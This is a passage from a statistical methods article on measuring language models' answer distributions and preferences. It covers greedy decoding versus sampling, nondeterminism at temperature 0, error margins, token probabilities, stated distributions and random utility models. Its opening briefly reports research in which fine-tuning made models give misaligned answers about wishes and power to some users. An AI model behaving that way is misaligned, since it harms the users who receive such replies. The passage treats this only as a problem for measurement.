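| I feel bored | 94.9 | 97.4 |

The effect was largest on questions about wishes and power. But averages also have a weakness, because very different sets of replies can produce the same score. An average of 66 could come from a third of replies scoring near 0 and the rest near 100, or from every reply being mildly off. Only in the first case would users occasionally get a dangerous answer from a model that usually behaves well.

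If a researcher had sampled one reply to each of the eight questions, and the misalignment rate were 7.5% on every question, the chance of seeing no misaligned reply would have been 0.925^8, or about 54%. If the rates differed between questions but had the same average, the chance would have been somewhat lower. Greedy decoding would probably have done worse. On a question where harmless replies have more than 90% of the probability, the greedy reply is most likely harmless too, and repeating the question produces the same reply. The researcher would probably have concluded that the training had done no damage. If the greedy reply to some question were harmful, the model would have looked harmful every time that question was asked.

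Sampling does not solve every problem with these rates. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies with different judge models and scoring rules, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. More samples would not have narrowed that range. They also found with Llama-3.1-8B that harmless training data can produce a rate of about 5%, so a rate of that size is hard to interpret on its own and the comparison with secure code is essential. When Schreiber and Goldstein made that comparison for 12 open-weight models, only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, got significantly worse in both training runs, and three others did in only one.

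### Where greedy decoding does better

Greedy decoding needs far fewer replies than repeated sampling. Cloud and colleagues needed at least 5,000 replies per model to measure one preference, while greedy decoding would have needed 50. For a one-token choice, greedy decoding is also better at identifying the more likely option. If A has a probability of 51% and B has 49%, a hundred samples will put B ahead about 38% of the time and produce a tie another 8% of the time. Greedy decoding will return A unless numerical errors change the result. A researcher who only needs to know which option a model favors on each of thousands of short questions may reasonably prefer greedy decoding.

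Greedy decoding also produces fewer malformed replies. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn arithmetic expressions into word problems without mathematical notation. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share of replies that passed an automatic check fell from 89.6% at T = 0 to 70.5% at T = 1. Accuracy was also highest at T = 0, so they used greedy decoding throughout, with the models' reasoning mode turned off.

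Sometimes only one answer matters. A company whose product runs at temperature 0 wants to know what that product will do, and has little interest in lower-ranked answers that its customers will never see.

### Accuracy on tests, from 2024 to 2026

Most direct comparisons of greedy decoding and sampling have used tests whose questions have correct answers. In two papers from 2024, greedy decoding looked like a sensible default.

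*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 on seven benchmarks, drawing 16 to 128 samples per question. Greedy decoding usually scored higher than the average sample. The gap was largest in programming, where Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. The gap was small on multiple-choice questions. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, sampling did slightly better for most models.

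In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) found less difference. They gave nine models a 100-question multiple-choice exam, with ten attempts per question, and no model's accuracy changed significantly between T = 0 and T = 1. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question version, with the same overall result. Its accuracy dropped above T = 1, and its text was incoherent by T = 1.6. They recommended a temperature of 0 for problem-solving because it made results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

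That advice is outdated for models that write long reasoning texts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight reasoning models competition mathematics problems. All nine sometimes got stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures. The researchers counted a reply as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, 30% of replies from OpenThinker3-1.5B looped, compared with 4% from QwQ-32B, the larger model that had produced OpenThinker3-1.5B's training data.

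Part of their explanation resembles the earlier example of an answer with seven wordings. Suppose a model, at some point in a proof, gives a 30% probability to restating a known fact and 70% to moving on. It can't distinguish the right next step from four others, so it gives each of the five 14%. Greedy decoding restates the fact, even though moving on is more than twice as likely. It does the same when the model reaches a similar point again, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. Sampling at T = 1 would move on 70% of the time at the first such point.

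Greedy decoding can lower a model's test scores. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) attributes the poor scores of two small models under greedy decoding, one of them a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, to loops and replies that hit the length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to two bits each and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of looping replies from 28.8% to 18.0%. A smaller model compressed in the same way did badly at both temperatures.

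Results are mixed for software agents, which work through a task over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three models ten times each on 500 programming tasks, at temperature 0 and at the developers' suggested settings. DeepSWE-preview did much better with sampling, while Devstral-2 did equally well either way.

| Model | Task | Greedy | Sampled |
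|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | School mathematics | 84.5% | 83.8% at T = 1 |
| Qwen2-7B | School mathematics | 83.5% | 72.0% at T = 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 61.7% | 73.3% at T = 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | Reasoning problems | 60.6% | 65.0% at T = 0.6 |
| DeepSWE-preview | Programming tasks | 20.4% | 31.4% at T = 1 |
| Devstral-2 | Programming tasks | 63.8% | 63.5% at T = 0.2 |

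Developers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures high enough to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). For short answers without reasoning, greedy decoding is still a good choice.

### Why accuracy does not settle how to measure preferences

The correct answer to a test question does not depend on the model, so a decoding method that produces it more often is better, even if it does so by distorting the model's distribution of answers. But a researcher studying preferences wants to measure that distribution. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question correctly 60% of the time. Greedy decoding could raise its accuracy to 100%. If the same model chose tea over coffee 60% of the time, reporting 100% would overstate how often it chooses tea by 40 percentage points.

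Song and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B how many karate classes a boy could miss before the cost per class exceeded his parents' limit. The greedy reply (four) was correct, but only about 11% of 128 sampled replies were. Four may still have been the most common answer, because the wrong replies differed from one another. Greedy decoding did well here for someone who wants the right answer. But if the question had been about preferences, a researcher using greedy decoding would have recorded an answer as the model's choice even though the model gives it only about one time in nine.

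Averages over many questions can hide such differences, as in the earlier example with 100 scenarios. Renze and Guven found that accuracy on individual problems in two of their exams, one in law-school logic and one in mathematics, changed significantly between temperature 0 and higher temperatures. The model tended to get a problem right every time or wrong every time at 0, while its results were more mixed at higher temperatures. The average over all problems still stayed about the same.

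Greedy decoding can also make an average less precise. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's true-or-false example, in which a model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Moving from T = 1 to T = 0 turns each probability into exactly 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single sampled reply per question also has a total variance of 1/4, but 1/6 comes from the random draws and only 1/12 from differences between questions. Repeated sampling can average away the 1/6. With greedy decoding, all of the variance lies between questions, so the only way to make the average more precise is to write more questions.

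Even if a model's preference is simply its most likely answer and the rest of the distribution is noise, greedy decoding is the right tool only for one-token answers, because it can miss the most likely answer in longer replies. Reasoning models can also get stuck in loops under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest ones. If difficult dilemmas have a similar effect, the questions that most divide a model's answers would also most often end without an answer.

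There is some direct evidence that pooling samples helps outside accuracy tests. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* compared the effort that models and people put into the same problems. The correlation was stronger when the researchers combined several sampled runs. They measured effort rather than preference, but their aim was also to describe the model's behaviour rather than to get its best answer.

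### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to the way computers add numbers. They store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

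Calculating a logit involves many additions, and their order can slightly change the result. The order varies because servers handle requests in batches, and the software uses an order that is efficient for the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. One user's logits can therefore change slightly because of other users' traffic, although no information passes between their conversations. Thinking Machines Lab found that the cause is not, as commonly explained, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

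Usually these changes are too small to matter. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can swap them, and the rest of the reply may differ. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

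Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close two tokens must be for batching to change which one ranks first. They ran a small Qwen model on the same texts singly and in batches of 32, and the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 points (0.19%). In every case, the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05. A 51/49 split between two tokens corresponds to a gap of 0.04, so the example at the start of this section is close enough for the top token to change. A similar test with a coarser 16-bit number format produced 320 changes. The smallest difference the researchers observed in that format was 0.0625, which is more than the gap in a 51/49 split. There were no changes with 32-bit numbers.

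Small rates add up in long replies. If the top token changes at 1% of steps, and the changes are independent, a 100-token reply has a 63% chance of containing at least one change. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared full solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% differed between the two batch sizes. They then trained the model to widen the gaps between its top tokens, which lowered the figure to 38.1% but reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

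One-token answers are much more stable, except near a tie, where repeated greedy replies can be seriously misleading. Suppose two options are tied, and batching shifts the gap between their logits by 0.0625 either way. At T = 1, the probability of A moves only between 48.4% and 51.6%, so sampling is barely affected. At T = 0, the same shift switches the answer between A and B. If a researcher asks 100 times at temperature 0 and gets A in 70 replies, the count reflects how often the server's traffic happened to shift the gap towards A and doesn't estimate the model's probability of A.

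Repeating a run a few times is not a reliable check either. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size did not affect one model's results on 512-token texts, but that batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of the gaps on 384-token texts. A researcher who tested only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy replies also changed with the type and number of graphics processors, and that 32-bit precision almost eliminated the variation. Someone who repeats a study a week later may also send a different prompt without knowing it, because some systems insert the current date into the hidden instructions before a conversation. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines such systems and reports that the model returned identical replies across runs when the researchers held the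 date fixed.

For agents, the differences between greedy runs are large enough to affect published comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times at temperature 0 with one set of tools, and its score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Variation in the tools and their timing may have contributed to this spread. The scores were no more consistent at temperature 0 than at the recommended settings, so a single greedy run can't replace several runs.

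Researchers with their own hardware can get exact repeatability, but it takes more time or memory. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the lab's repeatable software. The other option, using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Users of commercial models generally can't do either.

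### Choosing a decoding method

The right temperature depends on what the researcher wants to learn. The recommendations below assume the model accepts a temperature setting, which many current commercial models do not.

| Research aim | Decoding choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how strongly a model favours an answer | Many samples at T = 1, without truncation | One greedy reply cannot separate 51/49 from 99/1 |
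| Detect a change in preference after training | The same number of samples at T = 1 before and after | Include a control model with neutral training data |
| Estimate how often harmful replies occur | Many samples at T = 1 for each question | The rate also depends on the judge and the choice of questions |
| Find which of two one-token options leads | Greedy decoding, or token probabilities where available | Near-ties can flip with server load |
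| Score short factual answers without reasoning | Greedy decoding | A stable average can hide changes on individual questions |
| Score a reasoning model or an agent | Several runs at the developer's recommended temperature | Greedy replies may loop or never reach an answer |
| Predict what a product's users will see | The product's own settings | The results may not hold at other settings |
| Reproduce a text exactly | Greedy decoding with batch-independent software, on fixed hardware | Hidden instructions must also stay the same |

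## Estimating how often a model gives each answer

A choice frequency from a small sample can be far from the true probability. If a model gives answer A with probability p, and a researcher draws n independent samples, the share of A has a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of p.

Suppose A appears in 7 of 10 replies. The formula gives a standard error of 0.145 and a range of 42% to 98%, but it treats the observed 70% as the true p, which is unreliable with so few samples. The Wilson interval includes every value of p for which 7 out of 10 is within 1.96 standard errors of p, and it runs from 40% to 89%. Since this includes values below 50%, the model might lean slightly towards B.

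If a model gives an answer about half the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 385 samples (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, rounded up). Halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

| Samples | Margin near 50% | Margin near 10% | Upper limit for an answer that never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±8.3 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
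| 385 | ±5.0 points | ±3.0 points | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points | 0.03% |

The last column comes from (1 − p)^n, the chance that an answer with probability p never appears in n samples. With 100 samples, an answer with a probability of 2.95% still has a 5% chance of never appearing. As a rule of thumb, an answer that never appears in n samples could have a probability of up to 3/n.

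Comparing two shares takes more samples than estimating one, because both shares contain noise. If A rises from 70 in 100 replies to 80 in 100 after extra training, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, so the rise could be due to chance. With 400 samples both before and after training, the same rise would be more than three standard errors.

### Why many samples of one prompt do not replace many prompts

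These margins apply to one exact prompt. A researcher who asks whether a model generally favours, say, honesty over kindness wants to know about all the prompts that could have posed the question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from that larger set. With N prompts and K replies to each, the variance of the average is

(V + W/K) / N

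where V is how much the probability of the answer varies between prompts, and W is the average variance of a single reply to a given prompt. Extra replies shrink only the W/K part. In Miller's true-or-false example from earlier, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two replies per prompt instead of one cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds.

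So the same 1,000 replies can be worth very different amounts:

| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 100 replies each | 9.2 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 replies each | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 reply each | 1.6 points |

Applying the simple formula to the pooled replies gives about 1.6 points for every design. The correct figure for the first design is almost six times as large.

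Clustered standard errors correct this. For every pair of replies in the same group, they add the product of the two replies' deviations from the overall average to the simple variance. If replies within a group tend to deviate in the same direction, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also applies the correction to repeated replies to the same question. Replies to different wordings of one question belong in the same group too, since whatever is peculiar about that question is likely to affect them all.

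To compare two models on the same prompts, Miller recommends first calculating the difference between their scores on each prompt. In his example, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models.

V is irrelevant to someone who cares about only one prompt, such as the fixed instructions in a product. They only need to collect more replies.

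### What happens with four samples

Many studies spread a limited budget over a lot of prompts and take very few replies to each. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, had GPT-6 Luna play a student and choose between two tutors' answers. Each comparison used four prompts, which varied the order and labels of the answers, and four one-letter replies to each prompt. If k of the four replies chose A, they calculated the log-odds as

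log((k + ½) / (4 − k + ½))

Adding a half to each count keeps the log-odds finite when every answer to a prompt is the same. Four out of four becomes odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and three out of four becomes 70%.

The model gave the same answer all four times on 73% to 79% of prompts. Puech and colleagues then averaged the log-odds of the four prompts, so even a comparison with all 16 replies on one side came out at 90%. (Pooling the 16 replies before adding the halves would have given 33 to 1, or 97%.) All 16 replies agreed in 38% to 41% of comparisons, and one cannot tell from the data which of these had a true probability of 92% and which 99.9%. A weaker preference can also reach the 90% cap on a single prompt, since an answer with a probability of 85% will appear in all four replies about half the time.

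Puech and colleagues also split each prompt's replies into halves and estimated a reliability of 0.99 from how closely the halves agreed. This check can't detect the compression, because both halves are capped. The cap did little harm to their project, which needed realistic simulated clicks. When two of the researchers judged a sample of the capped comparisons, they chose the model's favourite 85% of the time. The cap would be a serious problem for a study of how strong a model's preferences are.

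### Sorting replies into answers

Simple rules for deciding which answer a free-text reply gives can be inaccurate. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of classifying models' replies to multiple-choice opinion questions against human labels. Matching strings of text was right 55% of the time. A small language model was right 35% of the time when given no examples, 96% after training on 80 labelled replies, and 99% after training on 1,000.

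Larger models may not need this training. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 sorted open-ended replies into five ordered categories. In a check of 100 replies, only four of its labels were two or more categories away from either human's label. This count leaves out disagreements of one category.

Errors in sorting replies bias the estimated shares, and taking more samples doesn't remove the bias. If a classifier mislabels 5% of replies in each direction, a true share of 90% shows up as 86%.

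Dropping refusals from the count hides how often a model declined to choose. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused as many as 51% of the opinion questions that Wang and colleagues asked. Suppose 100 replies contain 42 As, 18 Bs and 40 refusals. Without the refusals, A's share is 70%, which correctly describes what the model picks when it answers, but the model gave A in only 42% of its replies. Asking again until the model answers also hides the refusals.

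Unparseable replies are more like missing data, because the model may have chosen an answer that the software could not read. If the 40 replies were unreadable instead, the true share of A could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. The bias can be large when one answer is harder to parse. Suppose the model chooses A and B equally often, but the software can read 95% of the A replies and only 60% of the B replies. A would then make up 61% of the readable replies.

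It is best to repair malformed replies where possible, count refusals as a separate answer, and report how many replies remain unreadable. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) repaired replies about air travel by converting non-standard airport names into three-letter codes, then discarded the replies they could not interpret.

### Three ways to estimate the distribution

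Sampling is the most direct way to estimate an answer distribution, but there are two alternatives:

| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Asks for one answer many times and counts | Random error, and the cost of many replies |
| Token probabilities | Reads the model's probabilities at the point where it answers | Many models do not reveal them |
| Stated distribution | Asks the model to write a percentage for each answer | The percentages may not match its choices |

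If the answer is a single token at the start of the response, one request for token probabilities gives the frequencies that repeated sampling at T = 1 would converge to. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* used this method for ratings from 1 to 5. For models whose probabilities were unavailable, it used 10 samples at T = 1. A frequency estimated from 10 samples has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so small differences between the two groups of models could be noise.

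An answer's probability is harder to calculate when the answer has more than one token. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models to choose a number from 0 to 30 in two economic games. Some models write "23" as two tokens, so the researchers multiplied the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after "2". They counted "2" as a complete answer only if the model stopped there.

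The interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. Montero-Porras and colleagues added up the probabilities of the valid answers they could see, and excluded cases where the total was below 90% from analyses that needed the full distribution. This check is sensible, but it tends to exclude the cases where the model is most divided, which may be the most interesting ones in a study of preferences. The total is more likely to fall below 90% when a model spreads its probability over many numbers.

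### Averaging probabilities instead of choices

When a model writes other words before naming its choice, the probabilities can't be read at a fixed position. Sun and Zhang read them at what they call the pivot token, the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. In "I would choose Pampers", the pivot is the token that begins the brand name. In their nappy study, the pivot came at position 6.3 on average.

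For each reply, they rescale the probabilities of all the options at the pivot to add up to 1. They call the result the model belief, without claiming that the model believes anything. Ordinary sampling would record only that the answer was Pampers, while this method might record 0.8 for Pampers and 0.2 for Huggies. Averaging these numbers over many replies estimates the answer distribution.

Sun and Zhang prove that this works at T = 1 without truncation, even though each reply may reach the pivot through different text. Given the text before the pivot, the chance that the reply chooses Pampers is exactly the rescaled probability. Averaging this probability over all the texts that could come before the pivot therefore gives the overall chance of choosing Pampers.

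They also show how much noise the method removes. If b is the rescaled probability of an option in a given reply, then

variance of choices = variance of b + average of b(1 − b)

The last term is the noise from the final draw, and reading the probabilities removes it. In the earlier two-opening example, b for answer A is 0.4 after opening X and 1 after opening Y. The variance of b is 0.086, compared with 0.230 for the choices, so counting choices takes about 2.7 times as many replies to reach the same precision.

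The savings were much larger in the nappy study. Sun and Zhang fixed the price of Huggies at 30 cents, set Pampers at 16 prices from 25 to 40 cents, and asked GPT-4o 1,000 times at each price. It almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and about half the time at 34 cents. Using all the choices at 13 of the prices, they estimated price sensitivity, the change in the log-odds of buying for each extra cent, at −0.463. Each extra cent therefore multiplies the odds of buying Pampers rather than neither brand by about 0.63.

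With only one reply per price, the estimate averaged −8.754 from choices and −0.468 from probabilities. When the model makes a single choice at each of the 13 prices, it can easily switch from Pampers to Huggies at one price and never switch back, which makes it look far more sensitive to price than it is. Getting within 10% of −0.463 in 95% of attempts took 93 replies per price using choices and 5 using probabilities. Getting within 5% took 383 and 16. With the newer GPT-5.2, using probabilities reduced the number of replies needed by a smaller factor, about six.

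One of the method's three important limits is that temperature still affects the text before the pivot, even if the interface returns probabilities as they would be at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the model in the two-opening example writes opening X 69% of the time instead of 60%, so the average of b falls from 64% to 58%. This is closer to the true 64% than the 52% from counting choices, but more samples will not correct the remaining error.

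The method also assumes that the model keeps to the first option it names. If it corrects itself later, as a model did with a borrower's risk category in an earlier example, the pivot records the wrong answer. Forcing a one-word answer would prevent this, but when Sun and Zhang tried it, the format altered the behaviour they were measuring, making the model's choices change more sharply with price.

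Finally, reading the probabilities helps little when the model reasons first, because the reasoning usually determines the answer. In the earlier example, where 70% of reasoning texts support A, it lowers the variance by only about 5%.

### When the first token misleads

Before Sun and Zhang's work, researchers often read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the first token and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. Wang and colleagues compared these answers with what six models from 2023 wrote. On opinion questions, the disagreement rate was 66% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and as low as 13% for its 70-billion-parameter version.

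When first-token probabilities differ from the written answers, a common reason is that the model is likely to begin its reply with something other than a letter. If "Sure" has 95% of the probability and the four letters share the remaining 5%, the ranking of the letters is a poor guide to the answer that eventually follows. The model may also be about to refuse. An example in the prompt can distort the letters' probabilities too. When the prompt included a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

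*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt, except for a model whose first token usually matched its text. These results show that researchers must read token probabilities where the model gives its answer, and check that the listed options have most of the probability there. They are not evidence against using token probabilities in general.

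Reading answer letters can still fail on models that have not learned to follow instructions. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on individual people's browsing histories. On four-option control questions, reading the copies' answer letters was no more accurate than chance, while scoring the full text of each option gave 70% to 72% accuracy.

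### Asking the model for percentages

Stated distributions avoid most of these technical problems, and they work well for predicting human opinions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or Republicans answered surveys. They measured the error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.229, compared with 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers in one reply and 0.550 for its token probabilities. Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.363.

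Meister and colleagues found a similar gap in a simpler test. They told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities did not match the coin's bias, but the percentages it stated came much closer. The researchers concluded that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it.

More recent results are mostly similar. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were closer to human data when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. Models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour tended to do better with sampling.

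But describing people better doesn't mean measuring the model better. If a model is told that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and says "heads" in nearly every simulated flip, it is simulating the coin badly. Its token probabilities still correctly predict its answers, while the stated 60% does not.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) treats the percentages a model states as what it knows about a group, and its token probabilities as how it behaves. When three models answered World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a national group, the two methods gave different most likely answers for 37% of questions. They differed about as often when the models were not asked to represent anyone.

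The stated distributions were also much flatter. On a scale from 0 (one answer has all the probability) to 1 (all answers are equally likely), they averaged 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities and 0.77 for the human respondents. Most of the stated distributions' advantage came from this flatness. Their most likely answers were not consistently closer to the most common human answers.

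### The airport study

Huang and colleagues found an even wider gap. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose a destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis, either by naming one airport or by giving a probability for each of 300.

| Method | Temperature | Replies | Destinations | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice per reply | 0.2 | 300 | 1 | 100% |
| One choice per reply | 1 | 300 | 2 | 100% |
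| Stated distribution | 0.2 | 20 | 35 | 58% |
| Stated distribution | 1 | 18 | 34 | 46% |

When it named one airport, the model chose Chicago O'Hare every time at T = 0.2. At T = 1 it chose O'Hare in 97% of replies and Midway, Chicago's other airport, in the rest. No other destination appeared in 300 replies, so by the rule of thumb above, the combined probability of all the others is probably less than 1%. The stated distributions gave 54% to destinations outside the top five.

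Huang and colleagues decided that single choices fail to capture the structure of the distribution, and used stated distributions for the rest of their study. Stated distributions are a reasonable way to generate a plausible range of trips, but single choices are better data on what the model will choose. An agent built on this model and told to pick a destination would nearly always choose Chicago, whatever percentages the model might write if asked.

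Stated distributions can also change from one reply to the next. Each one contains many numbers but is still only one sample of text. Of the 74 pairs of replies the researchers compared, only 36 had exactly the same top five destinations.

### Which one is the model's preference?

If a preference is supposed to predict choices, choice frequencies are better evidence of it than the probabilities a model states. Sun and Zhang tested this by asking GPT-4o for its probability of buying each brand. The stated probability of Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price, while the model's choices went from almost always Pampers to mostly Huggies as the price rose. The stated probabilities alone would have suggested that price hardly affected the model's choices.

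The best argument for stated distributions is that forcing a model to choose one answer can make a small preference look overwhelming. A person who slightly prefers tea may order it every day, and someone counting the orders would not learn that coffee was a close second. Similarly, a model that picks O'Hare 97% of the time might rate several other airports almost as highly. A stated distribution could reveal this, but it could equally be the model's guess about where travellers tend to go, and we can't tell which from the airport data.

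A useful test is whether the stated percentages predict the model's behavior. For example, if they matched its choices once O'Hare was no longer available, they would be evidence of how it ranks the other airports. Until a study shows this for a given model and type of question, I would base claims about preference on the model's choices and treat its stated percentages as the answer to a different question.

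### Which models still return token probabilities

Access is patchy in late 2026, and mostly limited to models that answer without reasoning:

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Available |
| GPT-5.1 and the GPT-5.4 family | Available with reasoning off, with some faults |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available, because reasoning is always on |
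| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Available |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 9B | Available |

Even where OpenAI offers token probabilities, requests for them can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they had written but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. The probability of the chosen token is enough only when there are two possible answers.

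Some new models return probabilities as their main output. Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, takes a question with a fixed set of options and gives a probability for each. But Jev's probabilities cannot be substituted for another model's. When Puech and colleagues gave the same comparisons to Jev and GPT-6 Luna, the two models favoured the same answer 81% of the time, excluding ties.

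## From choice frequencies to utilities

A choice frequency describes one pair of options, and 500 options form 124,750 pairs. A researcher would rather summarise the choices by giving each option one number, its utility, with higher utilities predicting more frequent choice.

Random utility models convert choice frequencies into utilities by treating each choice as a comparison of two noisy scores. Each option's score is its utility plus a random amount that changes every time, and the option with the higher score is chosen. When the two utilities are close, the noise often determines which score is higher, so the split is near 50/50. As the gap between them grows, the noise matters less, until the option with the higher utility is chosen almost every time.

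### Thurstone's formula and Luce's

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest version in 1927. Each option's noise follows a normal distribution, so option A has an average utility μ_A and a variance σ²_A. If the noise in A and B is independent, then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / sqrt(σ²_A + σ²_B))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Equal utilities give Φ(0), or 50%. A gap as large as the square root in the denominator gives Φ(1), or 84%.

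Bradley and Terry published a simpler formula for pairs in 1952, and Luce extended it to longer menus in 1959. Luce gave every option a positive value v and made its probability equal to its share of the total, so A beats B with probability v_A / (v_A + v_B). The utility is the logarithm of v, as *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) sets out. With a noise scale s, this gives

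log(P(A) / P(B)) = (u_A − u_B) / s

Luce's formula is also a random utility model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) derives it from noise with a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) and Thurstone's from normal noise. According to *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), Luce's formula for pairs is a logistic regression and Thurstone's is a probit regression. The two formulas usually give similar predictions.

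Luce's formula has the same form as the softmax, with logits in place of utilities and temperature T in place of s. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that adding Gumbel noise, multiplied by T, to every logit and picking the highest total gives exactly the softmax probabilities. This is true of any softmax, so a description of sampling as noisy utility maximization always fits the choices within one prompt. It becomes a real claim about preferences only if the same utilities predict a language model's choices across many prompts.

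### Fitting three options by hand

Suppose a language model picks tea over coffee in 70 of 100 replies and coffee over water in 80 of 100. Set the utility of water to 0 and the noise scale to 1. By Luce's formula, the utility of coffee is log(80/20) = 1.39. The utility of tea is log(70/30) = 0.85 higher, or 2.23 if the two are added before rounding. The predicted odds of tea over water are 2.33 × 4 = 9.33 to 1, a probability of 90%. Thurstone's formula with equal variances predicts 91%.

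The remaining pair, tea and water, tests the utilities. The two counts are noisy, so they are compatible with any true share of tea over water from about 83% to 95%. If tea beats water in 90 of 100 replies, the utilities fit. If it wins only 75, the result is 2.8 standard errors below the prediction, and one number per drink does not describe the choices. If tea loses to water more often than it wins, the choices form a cycle, and no utilities can reproduce them.

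Thurstone's formula is harder to refute if every option has its own variance. By giving tea much noisier scores than coffee or water, a researcher could lower the prediction for tea over water almost to 70%. Giving coffee very noisy scores could raise it almost to 100%, so a result of 75% would fit perfectly. Testing this version requires many more comparisons per option, so that there are more data points than means and variances to estimate.

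### What the frequencies leave undetermined

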